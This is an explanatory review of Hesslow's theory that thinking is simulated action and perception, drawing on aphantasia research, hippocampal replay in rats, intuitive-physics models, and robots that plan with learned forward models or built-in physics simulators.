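There is plenty of evidence that the brain can produce perceptions internally. Imagining flashes of light activates the visual cortex, and imagining a touch on the arm activates the area that receives signals from the arm. Imagined faces, houses and chairs each produce a slightly different pattern of brain activity, as real ones do. Imagery can also have some of the effects of perception. People who point at a target through prisms that shift it sideways miss at first and then adapt. Hesslow cites experiments from 1979 in which people adapted just by imagining the errors.

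Researchers now often test the resemblance between seeing and imagining with a decoder, a program that learns to tell from brain activity what a person is seeing. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) reports that decoders trained only on seeing can also identify what people imagine, so the two kinds of brain activity must have something in common. But results differ on whether the resemblance extends to the early visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first arrive, or is confined to higher areas. This may be because the early areas represent fine detail, which only some tasks require.

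In *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026), imagining objects did not significantly activate the early visual cortex, although the researchers warn that this does not prove the area was uninvolved. Imagining objects did activate the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. Hesslow would expect this if covert actions drive imagery.

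Pylyshyn thought that no amount of such evidence would show that people think in pictures. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) proposed the default hypothesis that reasoning with images uses the same form of representation and the same processes as any other reasoning, and differs only in being about how things look. For instance, people who scan an imagined map take longer to reach distant points than near ones, as they would on a real map. The effect disappeared when Pylyshyn stopped asking them to imagine scanning, which suggests that they had been acting out what they knew about looking at maps.

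Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation, and that evidence about the brain is crucial. They also argued that both the similarities and differences between imagery and perception fit the view that images are picture-like. That makes it hard to say which finding would refute the view.

Hesslow denies that there are inner pictures, so Pylyshyn's criticism only partly applies to him. But his theory does require sensory activity to contribute to thinking, and a brain scan cannot establish that it does. The visual cortex might be active whenever people imagine a shape without helping them answer questions about it. If so, people who cannot visualize should answer those questions just as well.

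### Solving imagery tasks without imagery

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, which means they can barely call up visual images at will, or cannot do so at all. Researchers usually diagnose it with a questionnaire that asks people to picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate how vivid the image is. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025), by a philosopher who considers himself aphantasic, reviews the evidence that people with aphantasia perform remarkably like other people on tasks that seem to require imagery.

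The best known of these tasks is mental rotation. Participants see two three-dimensional shapes and judge whether one is a rotated version of the other. They take longer when the angle between the shapes is larger, and since 1971 many psychologists have taken this as a sign that people turn an image in their minds. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia also took longer at larger angles. Overall they were slower than the control group but made fewer errors, and they reported favouring analytic strategies over imagining the object turning. If those reports are accurate, taking longer at larger angles does not prove that someone is rotating an image.

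In *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, Suggate, Milton and Tree (2026) asked 48 people with aphantasia and 95 without it questions such as whether a lemon or an avocado is rounder. Those with aphantasia answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly, and the others 93 per cent. About half of those with aphantasia said they had reasoned from propositions about the objects, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Many of the questions may be easy to answer from general knowledge, which would make them a poor test of imagery in anyone.

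If people can solve such problems without simulated perception, then simulation is only one way of solving them. But people with aphantasia might simulate as others do, through imagery they are unaware of, in which case solving these problems could still require simulation. Hesslow's chain needs sensory activity that resembles perception, but it does not obviously need the person to experience an image.

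Some results point that way. In a 2022 experiment that Phillips describes, people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second, too briefly to put its angle into words, and reported the angle nine seconds later. People with aphantasia did as well as the others. In a similar experiment, researchers decoded the remembered angle from early visual areas equally well in both groups. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, also decoded imagined angles, but only three of their participants had aphantasia.

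Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, looked for simulation that happens automatically when people understand words. Thirty participants with aphantasia and 29 without it decided whether one thing was a physical part of another, as horns are part of a bull. In the harder version, the false pairs were also related, like "banana" and "chimpanzee", so word association was little help. In that version, ratings of how the objects look helped to predict response times in both groups, which Speed and colleagues take as evidence of unconscious simulation. But the ratings accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in those times.

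Unconscious imagery is testable only if its defenders specify effects it must have. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils shrink, and when they read a frightening story, they sweat. If each eye sees a different pattern, people see the two alternately, usually starting with the one they have just imagined. Phillips reports that people with aphantasia show none of these effects of imagery, even though frightening pictures do make them sweat. Defenders can reply that these people's unconscious images are too weak to produce the effects, but must then explain how such weak images support normal performance on difficult tasks.

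A more direct test compares brain activity during attempted imagery with activity during real seeing. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues used activity in the primary visual cortex to identify what people were trying to imagine, equally well with and without aphantasia. In people with aphantasia, the patterns did not match those of perception, so a decoder trained on one did not work on the other. The signals also came from the same side of the brain as the imagined pattern, whereas vision uses the opposite side. In UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), Joel Pearson, who worked on the study, describes these signals as a sort of image too weak or distorted to become conscious.

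Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object that activity should not count as imagery if it does not resemble perception. Even if it does count, it does not support Hesslow's theory, which assumes that resemblance. As Speed and colleagues recount, Cabbai and colleagues (2024) played evocative sounds, such as a flock of seagulls, to people with aphantasia. Researchers could decode the sounds from activity in their primary visual cortex when they just listened, but not when they tried to imagine the scene. Perceptual activity may therefore arise in these people automatically but not at will. This leaves Hesslow a narrower possibility, though nobody has shown that such activity helps them to solve anything.

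Phillips instead explains the puzzle by proposing that people with aphantasia lack imagery of how objects look but often keep spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they move. On his view, questionnaires about vividness miss spatial imagery. A patient known as MX, who had lost his visual imagery, still produced the electrical signal over the parietal cortex that normally accompanies mental rotation. Brain damage can also impair either kind of imagery and spare the other. Hesslow could accept all this, since people who rotate a shape spatially are still simulating a perception. But people with aphantasia also do well on questions such as which of two things is browner, where spatial imagery can't help. Stored facts seem more likely to explain at least those answers.

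### Looking ahead in the maze

Much less evidence bears directly on anticipation, the claim that preparing an action calls up its likely result. Hesslow mostly cites indirect evidence. People predict more accurately how far a glass of water can tilt before it spills if they imagine tilting it themselves. Some patients paralysed on one side feel their arm move when they try to move it. He also mentions contrary evidence that the cortex responds less to sensations people cause themselves, such as the sound of their own voice or a touch from their own hand. The brain presumably has to predict a sensation to dampen it, so these findings support the idea that it predicts the results of actions, but they do not show that a prediction is itself a faint perception.

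Recordings from rats' brains come closer to showing anticipation as it happens. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Once researchers know each cell's spot, they can work out from the firing which place the cells represent at any moment, even if the rat is somewhere else. In *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (2007), Adam Johnson and David Redish did this with rats in mazes with T-junctions. When a rat paused to choose, the represented place moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. It moved ahead more often than back along the path the rat had taken, so the rat was probably not just remembering the way there.

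This looks very much like what Hesslow supposes happened in Tolman and Gleitman's rats before they avoided the dark box. But he locates simulated perceptions in the sensory cortex, and these recordings come from the hippocampus. They also don't show whether a covert turn to the left set off the run down the left arm, the causal step his theory requires.

Place cells also fire in sequence when a rat rests or sleeps. This activity, called replay, retraces in a fraction of a second a route that takes seconds to run. In *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013), Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded such sequences in rats that searched an open arena for food and returned between searches to a well that reliably held some. Before a rat set off for that well, the sequences tended to lead from its current position towards the well. They predicted its path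 even when the combination of start and goal was new, so they could not have been only repeats of old routes.

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (2021), Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported a different result. Their rats chose among several arms of a maze, and the rewarded arm changed from time to time. What the rats replayed before a choice had no systematic relation to the arm they then entered. They more often replayed places where they had found food before and places they had not visited for some time, which suggests that replay may help maintain memories. An animal may consider an option and reject it, so looking ahead need not match the next choice. Still, a theory in which replay picks the next action should predict a closer connection than this.

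In *Awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples support spatial memory* (2012), Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted replay in rats by detecting the bursts of activity in which it usually occurs and cutting them short with electrical stimulation. The rats then made more errors on trips where they had to remember which arm of the maze they had last visited in order to choose the next, but not on the simpler trips back. This shows that replay matters, but not exactly what for, because rats would make such errors if they could not plan or if they could not remember.

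Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, propose that planning and remembering are closely connected. In their model, an animal replays the experience with the highest priority:

priority = gain × need

Gain is how much the animal's future choices would improve if it reconsidered that step, and need is how often it expects to be in that place again soon. When a rat has just found food, gain is highest for the steps that led there, and replay runs backwards from the food. When the rat is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, and replay runs forwards. The model explains both directions with one rule. In the model, an animal can also plan long before it makes a choice, which makes it harder to test planning by comparing each replay with the next move.

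Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an artificial neural network that could either move through a maze or pause to imagine a sequence of moves, called a rollout. Each rollout took time, and the network learned to pause when a rollout was worth the delay. People solving the same mazes tended to take longer in the situations where the network paused more. The network's rollouts also resembled hippocampal replay in rats. The model shows that replay could serve as planning and makes that idea precise enough to test, but a network can resemble a brain in these ways and still work differently inside.

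### How much reasoning is simulation?

People can predict events that they have never seen and take no part in. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013) that people do this with something like a video game's physics engine, which calculates approximately how objects fall and collide. They showed people pictures of 60 towers of blocks and asked how likely each was to fall. Their model simulated each tower several times, varying the blocks' positions slightly to reflect how imprecisely people see them, and measured how much of the tower fell. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's judgments.

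A simulation with exact positions fits people's judgments less well than one with random variation, because people expect a precariously balanced tower to fall even if it would stand. The model with random variation explains this error as well as many correct answers. It is evidence for prediction in general but hardly for covert action, since the people who judged the towers had no action to perform in the scene. In Hesslow's terms, one perception would be calling up the next without an action between them.

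People also make errors that imprecision cannot explain. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people physical scenes and asked for the probability of a single event or of two events together. People consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of the events alone, although this is logically impossible. Someone who counted the outcomes of simulations could not make this mistake. If a ball hits a block in 8 of 20 runs, it can hit the block and then roll off the table in at most 8.

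Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2016), in *The scope and limits of simulation in automated reasoning*, argue that simulation is often the wrong tool. Suppose someone shakes a closed tin of coins. Anyone can tell that the coins will stay inside, without knowing how many there are, what shape the tin is or how hard the person shakes it. A simulator would need a value for each of these, and a thousand runs would show only that no coin escaped in those runs. The rule that solid objects do not pass through walls is enough to answer the question. Davis and Marcus accept that simulation is useful when the details are known and affect the answer, as with a tower of blocks. In an earlier paper, they also complained that researchers chose tasks on which simulation models do well and neglected others on which people do badly.

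Supporters of simulation reply that people simulate only part of a scene, and only roughly. *Partial Mental Simulation Explains Fallacies in Physical Reasoning* (2021), by Ilona Bass and colleagues, uses this idea to explain why people sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. A person asked only whether a cup will fall may not simulate the ball that would knock it over. If the question is whether the ball will hit the cup and the cup will fall, the person includes the ball, so the two events together seem more likely than the fall alone. The researchers' model, which simulates only the objects it treats as relevant, closely matched people's answers.

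This reply risks explaining too much, because a simulation with enough missing parts can account for any error. It is more convincing when researchers predict in advance what people will leave out. Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Tomer Ullman (2025), in *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning*, make such a prediction for a ball that falls past obstacles towards a target. They propose that people simulate the ball's path until it seems to have a clear run, then extend it in a straight line. People should therefore answer faster when a straight path is available, even if a full simulation would take just as long, and should misjudge balls whose real path would curve. Both predictions were correct, which suggests that people do simulate but stop as soon as a shortcut looks good enough.

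## Robots that run on their own predictions

In an experiment by Lee and Thompson, people looked round a room, noting obstacles and marks on the floor. Then, without looking, they walked to the marks, avoided the obstacles and threw objects at targets almost as accurately as when they could see. If Hesslow is right, they may have done this by simulating roughly what they would have seen. A robot can try the same thing by using predicted sensor readings to steer once the real ones stop. Hesslow tested this idea with Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Tom Ziemke, at first without much success.

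### Selecting for accurate prediction

Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001), in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, used a computer simulation of the Khepera, a round robot 55 millimetres across with two motorized wheels. Its eight infrared sensors detected walls only within about 55 millimetres. A small neural network received the eight readings and a copy of its own previous internal state. It produced two motor commands and a prediction of the next eight readings.

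The researchers found the network's weights by artificial evolution. In each generation they tested 150 networks and picked the 60 that drove best, meaning fast, straight and without collisions. From these they picked the 30 that predicted best, and copied them with random changes to make the next generation. After evolution, the robots drove for 200 or 250 time steps with their sensors on and then for ten steps on predictions alone. They had five of these blind phases, separated by 40 steps with their sensors on. The wheels kept turning during the blind phases, so the robots drove badly if their predictions were bad.

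The two runs that the paper shows in detail had only one collision, but the robots came close to the walls and usually failed to start a turn when they should have. The networks had learned to predict some of the side sensors, which responded to the corridor walls most of the time, but not the front sensors, which responded only when a wall was straight ahead and very close. If a front sensor's reading changed in 4 steps out of 100, a network that always predicted no change would be right 96 times. Evolution would then select only weakly for networks that also predicted the other four steps, even though those are the steps in which the robot has to turn.

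Jirenhed and colleagues concluded that the failure was evidence neither for nor against Hesslow's theory. They suspected that the network was too small and that the sensors' range was too short, since Lee and Thompson's subjects had seen the whole room. That is reasonable, but if a failure caused by a poor network doesn't count against the theory, a success would show only that the mechanism can work, not that brains use it.

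### Selecting for good blind driving

Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, changed the sensor, the surroundings and the reward. The new simulated sensor detected rods up to about 30 centimetres away, so its readings changed gradually as the robot approached one. The robot drove round a circuit of four corridors of equal length, with a rod beyond the end of each. It could not sense the walls and had to avoid them by sensing the rods.

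The controller now consisted of two networks without memory. The sensorimotor module, an inverse model, turned ten sensor readings into two wheel speeds by way of five hidden units, which are the units between a network's input and its output. The prediction module, a forward model, took the readings and the wheel speeds and predicted the next ten readings by way of ten hidden units. (The paper describes it as a 10–10–10 network, apparently leaving out the two wheel speeds.)

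The researchers evolved the sensorimotor module first, using real readings. At each time step a robot earned

f = v(left) + v(right) − |v(left) − v(right)|

where v is a wheel's speed, with 1 for full speed forward, 0.5 for standing still and 0 for full speed backward. A robot driving straight ahead at full speed earned 2 points per step. If it slowed its right wheel to 0.6 in order to turn, it earned 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. It therefore did best by driving fast and turning no more than necessary to avoid the walls.

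They then evolved the prediction module with the same formula, while the robot drove on predictions alone. The formula did not directly reward accurate predictions. In the run the paper analyses most closely, the robot drove one lap with its sensor and a second lap blind. The blind lap lasted more than 100 steps and included four well-timed turns, and its path was hard to distinguish from the first lap's. Some robots drove blind for hundreds of steps.

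Many blind runs still eventually ended in a collision. In one, the robot turned too early at the first corner. When the researchers repeated this run without walls, the robot traced the shape of the circuit quite accurately, but at the wrong angle. Success also depended on how the robot drove. Some sensorimotor modules drove straight at a rod and then turned sharply, and the researchers never found a prediction module that could simulate the resulting readings. They also failed to evolve the two modules together, although they had expected this to favour driving that was easy to predict.

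### Was the robot simulating perception?

None of the prediction modules the researchers found gave the robot readings that looked like real ones. The robot also controlled its turns differently when blind. On the sighted lap, one hidden unit was active while a rod was in view and kept the right wheel turning. When the robot lost sight of the rod, the unit became less active, the right wheel slowed and the robot turned right for five steps. On the blind lap, the same unit was fully active throughout. Two other hidden units slowed the right wheel instead, and the turn took four steps.

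Accurate predictions would have made the blind lap impossible. During a turn no rod is in view, so the real readings stay at the same low level, s, for several steps until the next rod appears. The robot's next prediction from s is f(s, g(s)), where g is the sensorimotor module and f the prediction module. Early in the turn, an accurate prediction would be s again. But a network without memory always gives the same output for the same input, so it would return s at every later step too, and the robot would never stop turning. The self-generated readings therefore had to keep changing during the turn to provide a count of the steps. Several of them did, rising or falling gradually where the real readings jumped.

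Ziemke and his co-authors say that this may not be simulation of perception in a narrow sense, because the patterns are too dissimilar. They suggest looking for the robot's equivalent of a perception in the hidden units, two of which behaved roughly alike on both laps. But they acknowledge that hidden units that have to produce similar wheel speeds are likely to behave similarly anyway, and they leave open whether it makes sense to call such activity a perception.

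According to *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen*, Onofrio Gigliotta and colleagues argued in 2010 that a simulation should be judged by whether it supports successful behaviour, not by whether it matches real input. The robot met that standard. Hesslow's theory also requires imagined perceptions to resemble real ones. A prediction that resembles a real reading could help the robot with a new task, such as noticing that someone has moved a rod. A signal that counts steps is probably useless outside the circuit for which it evolved.

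The experiment also leaves out half of Hesslow's theory. The robot carried out every action it prepared, so none of its actions was covert, and it never compared one action with another. The experiment showed that a network's predictions can replace perceptions well enough to steer a robot, at least on a very simple course.

### Imagined routes through an apartment

The robot in *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* held its actions back. It was a simulated Kompaï, a wheeled robot designed for homes. A person used a joypad to steer it four times each from the storage room to the kitchen, from the bed to the television and from the bathroom to the lift. The program recorded two motor values and 20 distances from a laser scanner 20 times a second.

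From these 12 demonstrations, the program learned rules that predict the next readings and actions from the preceding ones. When a short sequence was not enough to predict what came next, the program learned a longer one. Learning such rules is close to what Hesslow means by association. To give the robot a goal, the researchers assigned full weight to the rules learned on the route to that goal and a tenth of that weight to all other rules. The robot could then start on one demonstrated route and switch to another where the two met.

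Three starting points and three goals made nine pairs, six of which nobody had demonstrated. The robot attempted each pair 20 times overtly and 20 times covertly, for a total of 360 trials. In a covert trial, the program received one real sensor reading at the start and then only its own predictions.

| Result | Overt trials | Covert trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct goal | 65% | 75% |
| Wrong goal | 29% | 7% |
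| No goal | 6% | 18% |

Simulations of new routes often succeeded, which supports Hesslow's view that linked associations can produce a journey nobody has made. The paper also suggests that the higher success rate in covert trials may help explain why mental practice benefits athletes, since a difficult skill may be easier to perform in imagination.

The higher success rate in the covert trials is also a problem for a robot that simulates in order to decide, because a faithful simulation would succeed as often as the real robot and fail in the same ways. Of the overt trials that reached any goal, 31 per cent reached the wrong one, compared with 9 per cent of the covert trials. A robot that used its simulations to estimate the risk of ending up at the television instead of in the kitchen would therefore greatly underestimate it. One likely reason for the difference is that the rules came from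 demonstrations that had all gone well. When the real robot drifts towards a door frame, it gets readings that contradict its rules, which doesn't happen in a simulation.

The paper links the higher success rate to smaller prediction errors in covert trials. But a covert trial has no real readings, so the program calculates the error by treating its own predictions as observations. A small error therefore means only that the simulation is consistent with the rules. The researchers also had to judge where each covert trial ended by looking at plots of the imagined laser readings.

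Imagined trips took different amounts of time from real ones, although the researchers had expected them to match because the simulation ran at the same 20 steps per second as the real robot. A typical imagined trip from the storage room to the television took 30 seconds, compared with 18 for the real trip. Nearly all the extra time went on leaving the storage room, where many rules matched at once and the predicted readings probably wavered between them. A typical imagined trip from the bed to the lift took 18 seconds, compared with 29 in reality. The readings just beyond one doorway resembled those in front of the lift, so the simulation jumped from one place to the other and skipped the corridor between them.

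Both of these simulations counted as successes. If human imagery has similar faults, a delay in one part of an imagined walk could offset a gap in another, and the imagined walk could take as long as the real one despite being inaccurate. This further weakens the evidence from people whose imagined and real walks took equally long.

### How small errors grow

How fast errors accumulate in a rollout depends on two quantities. Let e be the largest error that the forward model makes in a single step. Let L be the amplification, the largest factor by which one turn of the loop can multiply an error that is already there. The error E then obeys

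E(k+1) ≤ L × E(k) + e

Starting from no error, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After k steps the sum is

E(k) ≤ e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, this formula would divide by zero, but the sum is simply ke. For a one-step error of 1 centimetre and 50 steps, the bounds are:

| Amplification L | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 50 cm |
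| 1.1 | 1,164 cm, or about 11.6 m |

With L = 0.9, old errors shrink by a tenth at every step, and the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres however long the simulation runs. Errors shrink in a similar way when a simulated robot steers back to the middle of a corridor, because the steering also corrects sideways errors in its imagined position. With L = 1.1, fifty steps are enough to make the prediction worthless. Errors grow especially fast at junctions, where a small difference in position can decide whether the robot turns left or right.

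Halving the one-step error at L = 1.1 still leaves a bound of 5.8 metres, while reducing L to 1 instead lowers it to 50 centimetres. The total error depends on how much the loop amplifies or shrinks each error, as well as on the error's initial size. This is another reason why rewarding one-step accuracy, as Jirenhed and his colleagues did, may not produce a good simulation.

The formula gives the worst case. Random, independent errors partly cancel, unlike errors that always point the same way. If random, independent errors have a typical size of 1 centimetre and L = 1, the typical total after 50 steps is about √50, or 7 centimetres. Results with robots vary accordingly. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* mentions a 2004 model in which errors accumulated as the chain grew longer, and a 2003 model in which they did not.

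A designer can also reduce k by having the robot predict in larger units. In 2005, John Stening and colleagues built a two-level controller whose upper level simulated the robot's surroundings in categories such as "corner" and "corridor". At that level, a lap of Ziemke's circuit would take eight predictions instead of more than 100. Hesslow's imagined trip to Paris saves steps in the same way.

### Recognizing a dead end without entering it

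Hoffmann's *Perception through Visuomotor Anticipation in a Mobile Robot* used a real robot and a task in which small position errors matter less. The robot stood in front of an arrangement of bricks and took one 360-degree picture. Without moving, it had to decide whether it faced a dead end or a passage by simulating a drive between the bricks. On this approach, a dead end is whatever this particular robot cannot get through, so a smaller robot might correctly classify the same bricks as a passage.

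The robot had learned its forward model from more than 9,000 two-second movements among similar bricks. The program shrank each picture to 40 by 40 pixels, and a separate small network predicted each pixel from the wheel speeds and the surrounding pixels in the previous picture. After a few chained predictions, noise ruined the picture. Hoffmann therefore cleaned the picture after each prediction by dividing it into small patches and adjusting each one to fit the patterns found in real pictures.

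In the formula, cleaning lowers the amplification of errors that make a picture look unrealistic. It cannot remove a realistic error, such as a brick in slightly the wrong place. When Hoffmann made the cleaning too strong, bricks sometimes vanished and dead ends turned into passages. When he made it too weak, new bricks emerged from the noise and blocked real passages.

Hoffmann trained the system six times and tested each version on 16 arrangements. Four versions classified all of them correctly, one misclassified a single passage and one misclassified four, for a total of 91 correct answers out of 96. The simulated robot followed an obstacle-avoidance rule written by Hoffmann and needed about 17 predictions per arrangement. He also tried a search that considered both a left and a right turn at every branching point. This took about 500 predictions per arrangement and was no more accurate.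 Searching beyond a certain depth led to more mistakes, because every extra path was another chance for a brick to appear or vanish in the predictions.

Hoffmann points out that the robot could not have driven a long imagined path without looking again, because the predicted positions were slightly wrong and the real wheels did not keep exactly to the commanded speed. He suggests carrying out only the first few steps, taking a new picture and simulating again. This prevents errors from building up. It also partly accepts Brooks's position, since the robot keeps checking its model against the world.

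Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller (2016), in *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation*, gave a similar robot a harder version of the task. (An affordance is an action that an object or place allows an agent to take, such as passing through.) They described each obstacle by its width and its horizontal and vertical position in the picture, and predicted these three numbers instead of pixels. After 50 chained predictions, the predicted horizontal position was wrong by 35.5 pixels on average, or about 8 degrees of the robot's all-round view. If the error grew evenly, as it can when L is 1, that is about 0.7 pixels per step. But they measured this error on the same drives they had used to derive the forward model, so it may be larger on other drives.

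The simulations also needed correcting. The forward model sometimes predicted that a distant obstacle would grow larger while moving away as the robot drove forward, which is impossible. After each step, the program adjusted the obstacle's width and vertical position towards the relationship seen in real pictures. The average horizontal error rose slightly, to 40.6 pixels, but long simulations became more stable.

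The robot learned its inverse model partly from simulated movements. Starting from a real picture, it simulated short sequences of movements and looked for one that avoided collisions with as little turning as possible. It then learned to associate the picture with the first movement of that sequence. To classify an arrangement, it simulated up to 30 drives of up to 60 steps each. If any drive got through without a collision or too many turns, the robot classified the arrangement as a corridor, and otherwise as a dead end.

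The researchers tested this on 20 real dead ends and 40 real corridors, ten times each. The best version recognized 91.3 per cent of the corridors and every dead end. The perfect score for dead ends is less impressive because "dead end" was the default answer, and a version that recognized only 4.8 per cent of the corridors also achieved it. The test also left out borderline cases, since the gaps were at most 65 centimetres wide in dead ends and at least 85 in corridors.

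In the most successful version using random movements, the robot recognized 76.5 per cent of the corridors and 95.5 per cent of the dead ends. Much of its success therefore came from having a forward model and trying many paths. Using the trained inverse model improved the results further and required less than a fifth as many predictions. With one method of handling repeated left and right turns, the robot recognized only 65.8 per cent of the real corridors, although the method had worked in an earlier study done entirely in simulation. Schenck and colleagues see this as a reason to test such systems on real robots.

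These robots use covert action to understand what they see, which extends Hesslow's idea from thinking to perceiving. The idea probably does not apply to all perception. As Hoffmann notes, people can tell a picture of an animal from other pictures in about 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a chain of simulated movements.

### Stopping an action before it happens

Researchers chose in advance what Hoffmann's and Schenck's robots should simulate and what would count as success. In Hesslow's theory, the emotion aroused by a predicted perception determines whether an action goes ahead. In *Consciousness, Emotion, and Imagination*, Shanahan (2005) built this mechanism into the controller of a simulated Khepera robot with a camera. The controller had almost 40,000 artificial neurons, in groups that Shanahan named after parts of the brain.

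One loop responds to the camera image by recommending actions and giving each a salience, a number that represents its urgency. A veto blocks even the most salient action until its salience passes a threshold. Meanwhile, a second loop calls up the picture that would probably follow the action. If the picture is desirable, "reward" neurons raise the action's salience, and if it is undesirable, "punish" neurons lower it.

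Shanahan describes an example with three coloured cylinders. The robot sees the green one, which prompts it to turn right and, less strongly, to turn left. A purely reactive robot would turn right at once, but in this robot the proposed right turn calls up a picture of the red cylinder. The punish neurons become active and the salience of the right turn falls. The left turn takes its place and calls up a picture of the blue cylinder. The reward neurons become active, the veto ends and the robot turns left. This takes 23 processing cycles, or about 17 seconds on the computer Shanahan used.

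This is nearly Hesslow's account of Tolman and Gleitman's rats, with the red cylinder in place of the dark box. It shows that the account is complete enough to run as a program, but the paper describes only a single run with two possible turns and gives no success rate, which is too little to judge how well the program works in general. Shanahan acknowledges that the system ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and has only a crude way of returning to an earlier choice. He also puts words like "emotional" in quotation marks when he applies them to such a simple robot.

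### New uses for old movements

Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, at Bielefeld University, began with a robot that could already walk without planning. In *Mental States as Emergent Properties*, they define cognition as the ability to plan ahead and follow Hesslow in thinking that mental simulation makes this possible. They compare the planning part of their controller to a parasite because it can do nothing without the walking part.

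*ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (Schilling and Cruse, 2017) describes how the two parts work together. The robot has six legs with three joints each. Every leg has its own controller, modelled on the stick insect, with one network for swinging the leg through the air and another for pushing against the ground. A regular gait emerges without a central program to set the order of the steps, because neighbouring legs influence each other and all are attached to the same body.

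The controller also contains a body model, a network that represents the geometry of the body and legs. In ordinary walking, it acts as an inverse model and computes how the joints of the standing legs must move together. If a detector signals that the robot is about to lose its balance, a switch disconnects the motors and sends the leg controllers' commands to the body model instead. The body model then acts as a forward model and predicts the posture those commands would produce. The leg controllers respond to this predicted posture as they would to a real one, so the robot simulates walking while its legs stand still.

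Simulating the same steps again would lead to the same fall, so the planner activates a movement that the robot would not normally make in this situation. It tends to start with the legs closest to the problem, chooses partly at random and keeps a record of what it has tried. If the simulated robot stays upright for about four seconds, the real legs carry out the movement. If not, the planner returns to the robot's actual posture and tries another movement.

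In the paper's main example, the left hind leg has to lift, but two of the legs that should then carry the weight are too far forward, so the robot would tip over backwards. The planner first tries to keep pushing with the left hind leg, but the simulated robot still loses its balance. The planner then tries swinging the left middle leg backwards, a movement used in backward walking. This works in simulation and then on the real robot, which continues walking.

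Schilling and Cruse also measured how often the robot needed to plan. In 100 runs they made one leg step too far forward, and the walking controller recovered every time without planning. In another 100 runs they did this to two legs, and the robot became unstable eight times. The planner found a solution in all eight cases, though in two of them slowing down was enough. Even occasional planning was worth having, because the robot would otherwise have fallen in those eight runs. Brooks could point out that reacting was sufficient in the other 192.

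The robot in these tests was itself a computer simulation. Schilling, Paskarbeit and colleagues (2022), in *From Adaptive Locomotion to Predictive Action Selection*, later used the same approach on a real six-legged robot. In three scenarios, the robot tried out plans internally and then carried them out on ground with uncertain footholds.

ReaCog fits Hesslow's theory well in that the same leg controllers produce both real and simulated steps. Its body model fits less well. The model also helps with ordinary walking, but it is a separate network whose designers built in the body's geometry, which makes it more like Grush's emulator than a set of learned associations. It represents only the robot's own body, so it can't foresee a collision with a wall or another robot. One way to add that ability is to put a complete physics simulator inside the robot.

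## Robots that carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings

Roboticists usually test a new controller on a simulated robot before they try it on a real one. Simulators such as Webots, Gazebo and Stage contain a model of the robot's body, sensors and motors, a model of its surroundings, and rules for how the two interact. Some robots also use such a simulator while they work. A program running alongside the controller sets up the simulated world to match the real one, simulates a possible action for some seconds and records the result. It then resets the simulated world and tries the next action.

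The simulated world includes walls and other moving objects, so the robot, unlike ReaCog, can foresee collisions. But people write most of the model in advance, whereas Hoffmann's robot learned its forward model from its own movements.

### Functional imagination

Hugo Marques and Owen Holland, who worked on machine consciousness at the University of Essex, called this ability functional imagination. *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination* (2008), which they wrote with Newcombe, defines it as the ability of an embodied agent to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would then sense, and behave better as a result. A computer that forecasts the weather does not qualify because it is not simulating its own behaviour, and neither does a robot that simulates its options but ignores the results.

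Marques and colleagues also identified five components of an architecture for functional imagination and claimed that these may be both necessary and sufficient. A working robot can support the claim that they are sufficient but cannot show that they are necessary, because another robot might achieve functional imagination without one of them.

Marques and his colleagues used a robot called CRONOS. *The Anthropomimetic Principle* (Holland and Knight, 2006) calls it anthropomimetic, meaning that it imitates the structures inside a human body as well as the outward shape. CRONOS has a skeleton with 42 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and elastic actuators that behave somewhat like muscles. Such a body is very hard to control because moving one part disturbs the others. Marques and his colleagues therefore built SIMNOS, a detailed physics-based model of CRONOS, and placed it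 in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings.

*Anthropomimetic Machines* (2010), a repost of a 2008 workshop abstract by Marques, Knight and colleagues, describes the test, in which CRONOS had to knock over an object on a table. The robot tried possible movements on SIMNOS, and the program turned each result into pictures, which the robot's own sensory system evaluated. When a movement worked in simulation, CRONOS carried it out. The abstract reports a successful implementation but gives no success rate. The task also required little precision, because an arm that is a few centimetres off can still knock over an object it might fail to grasp.

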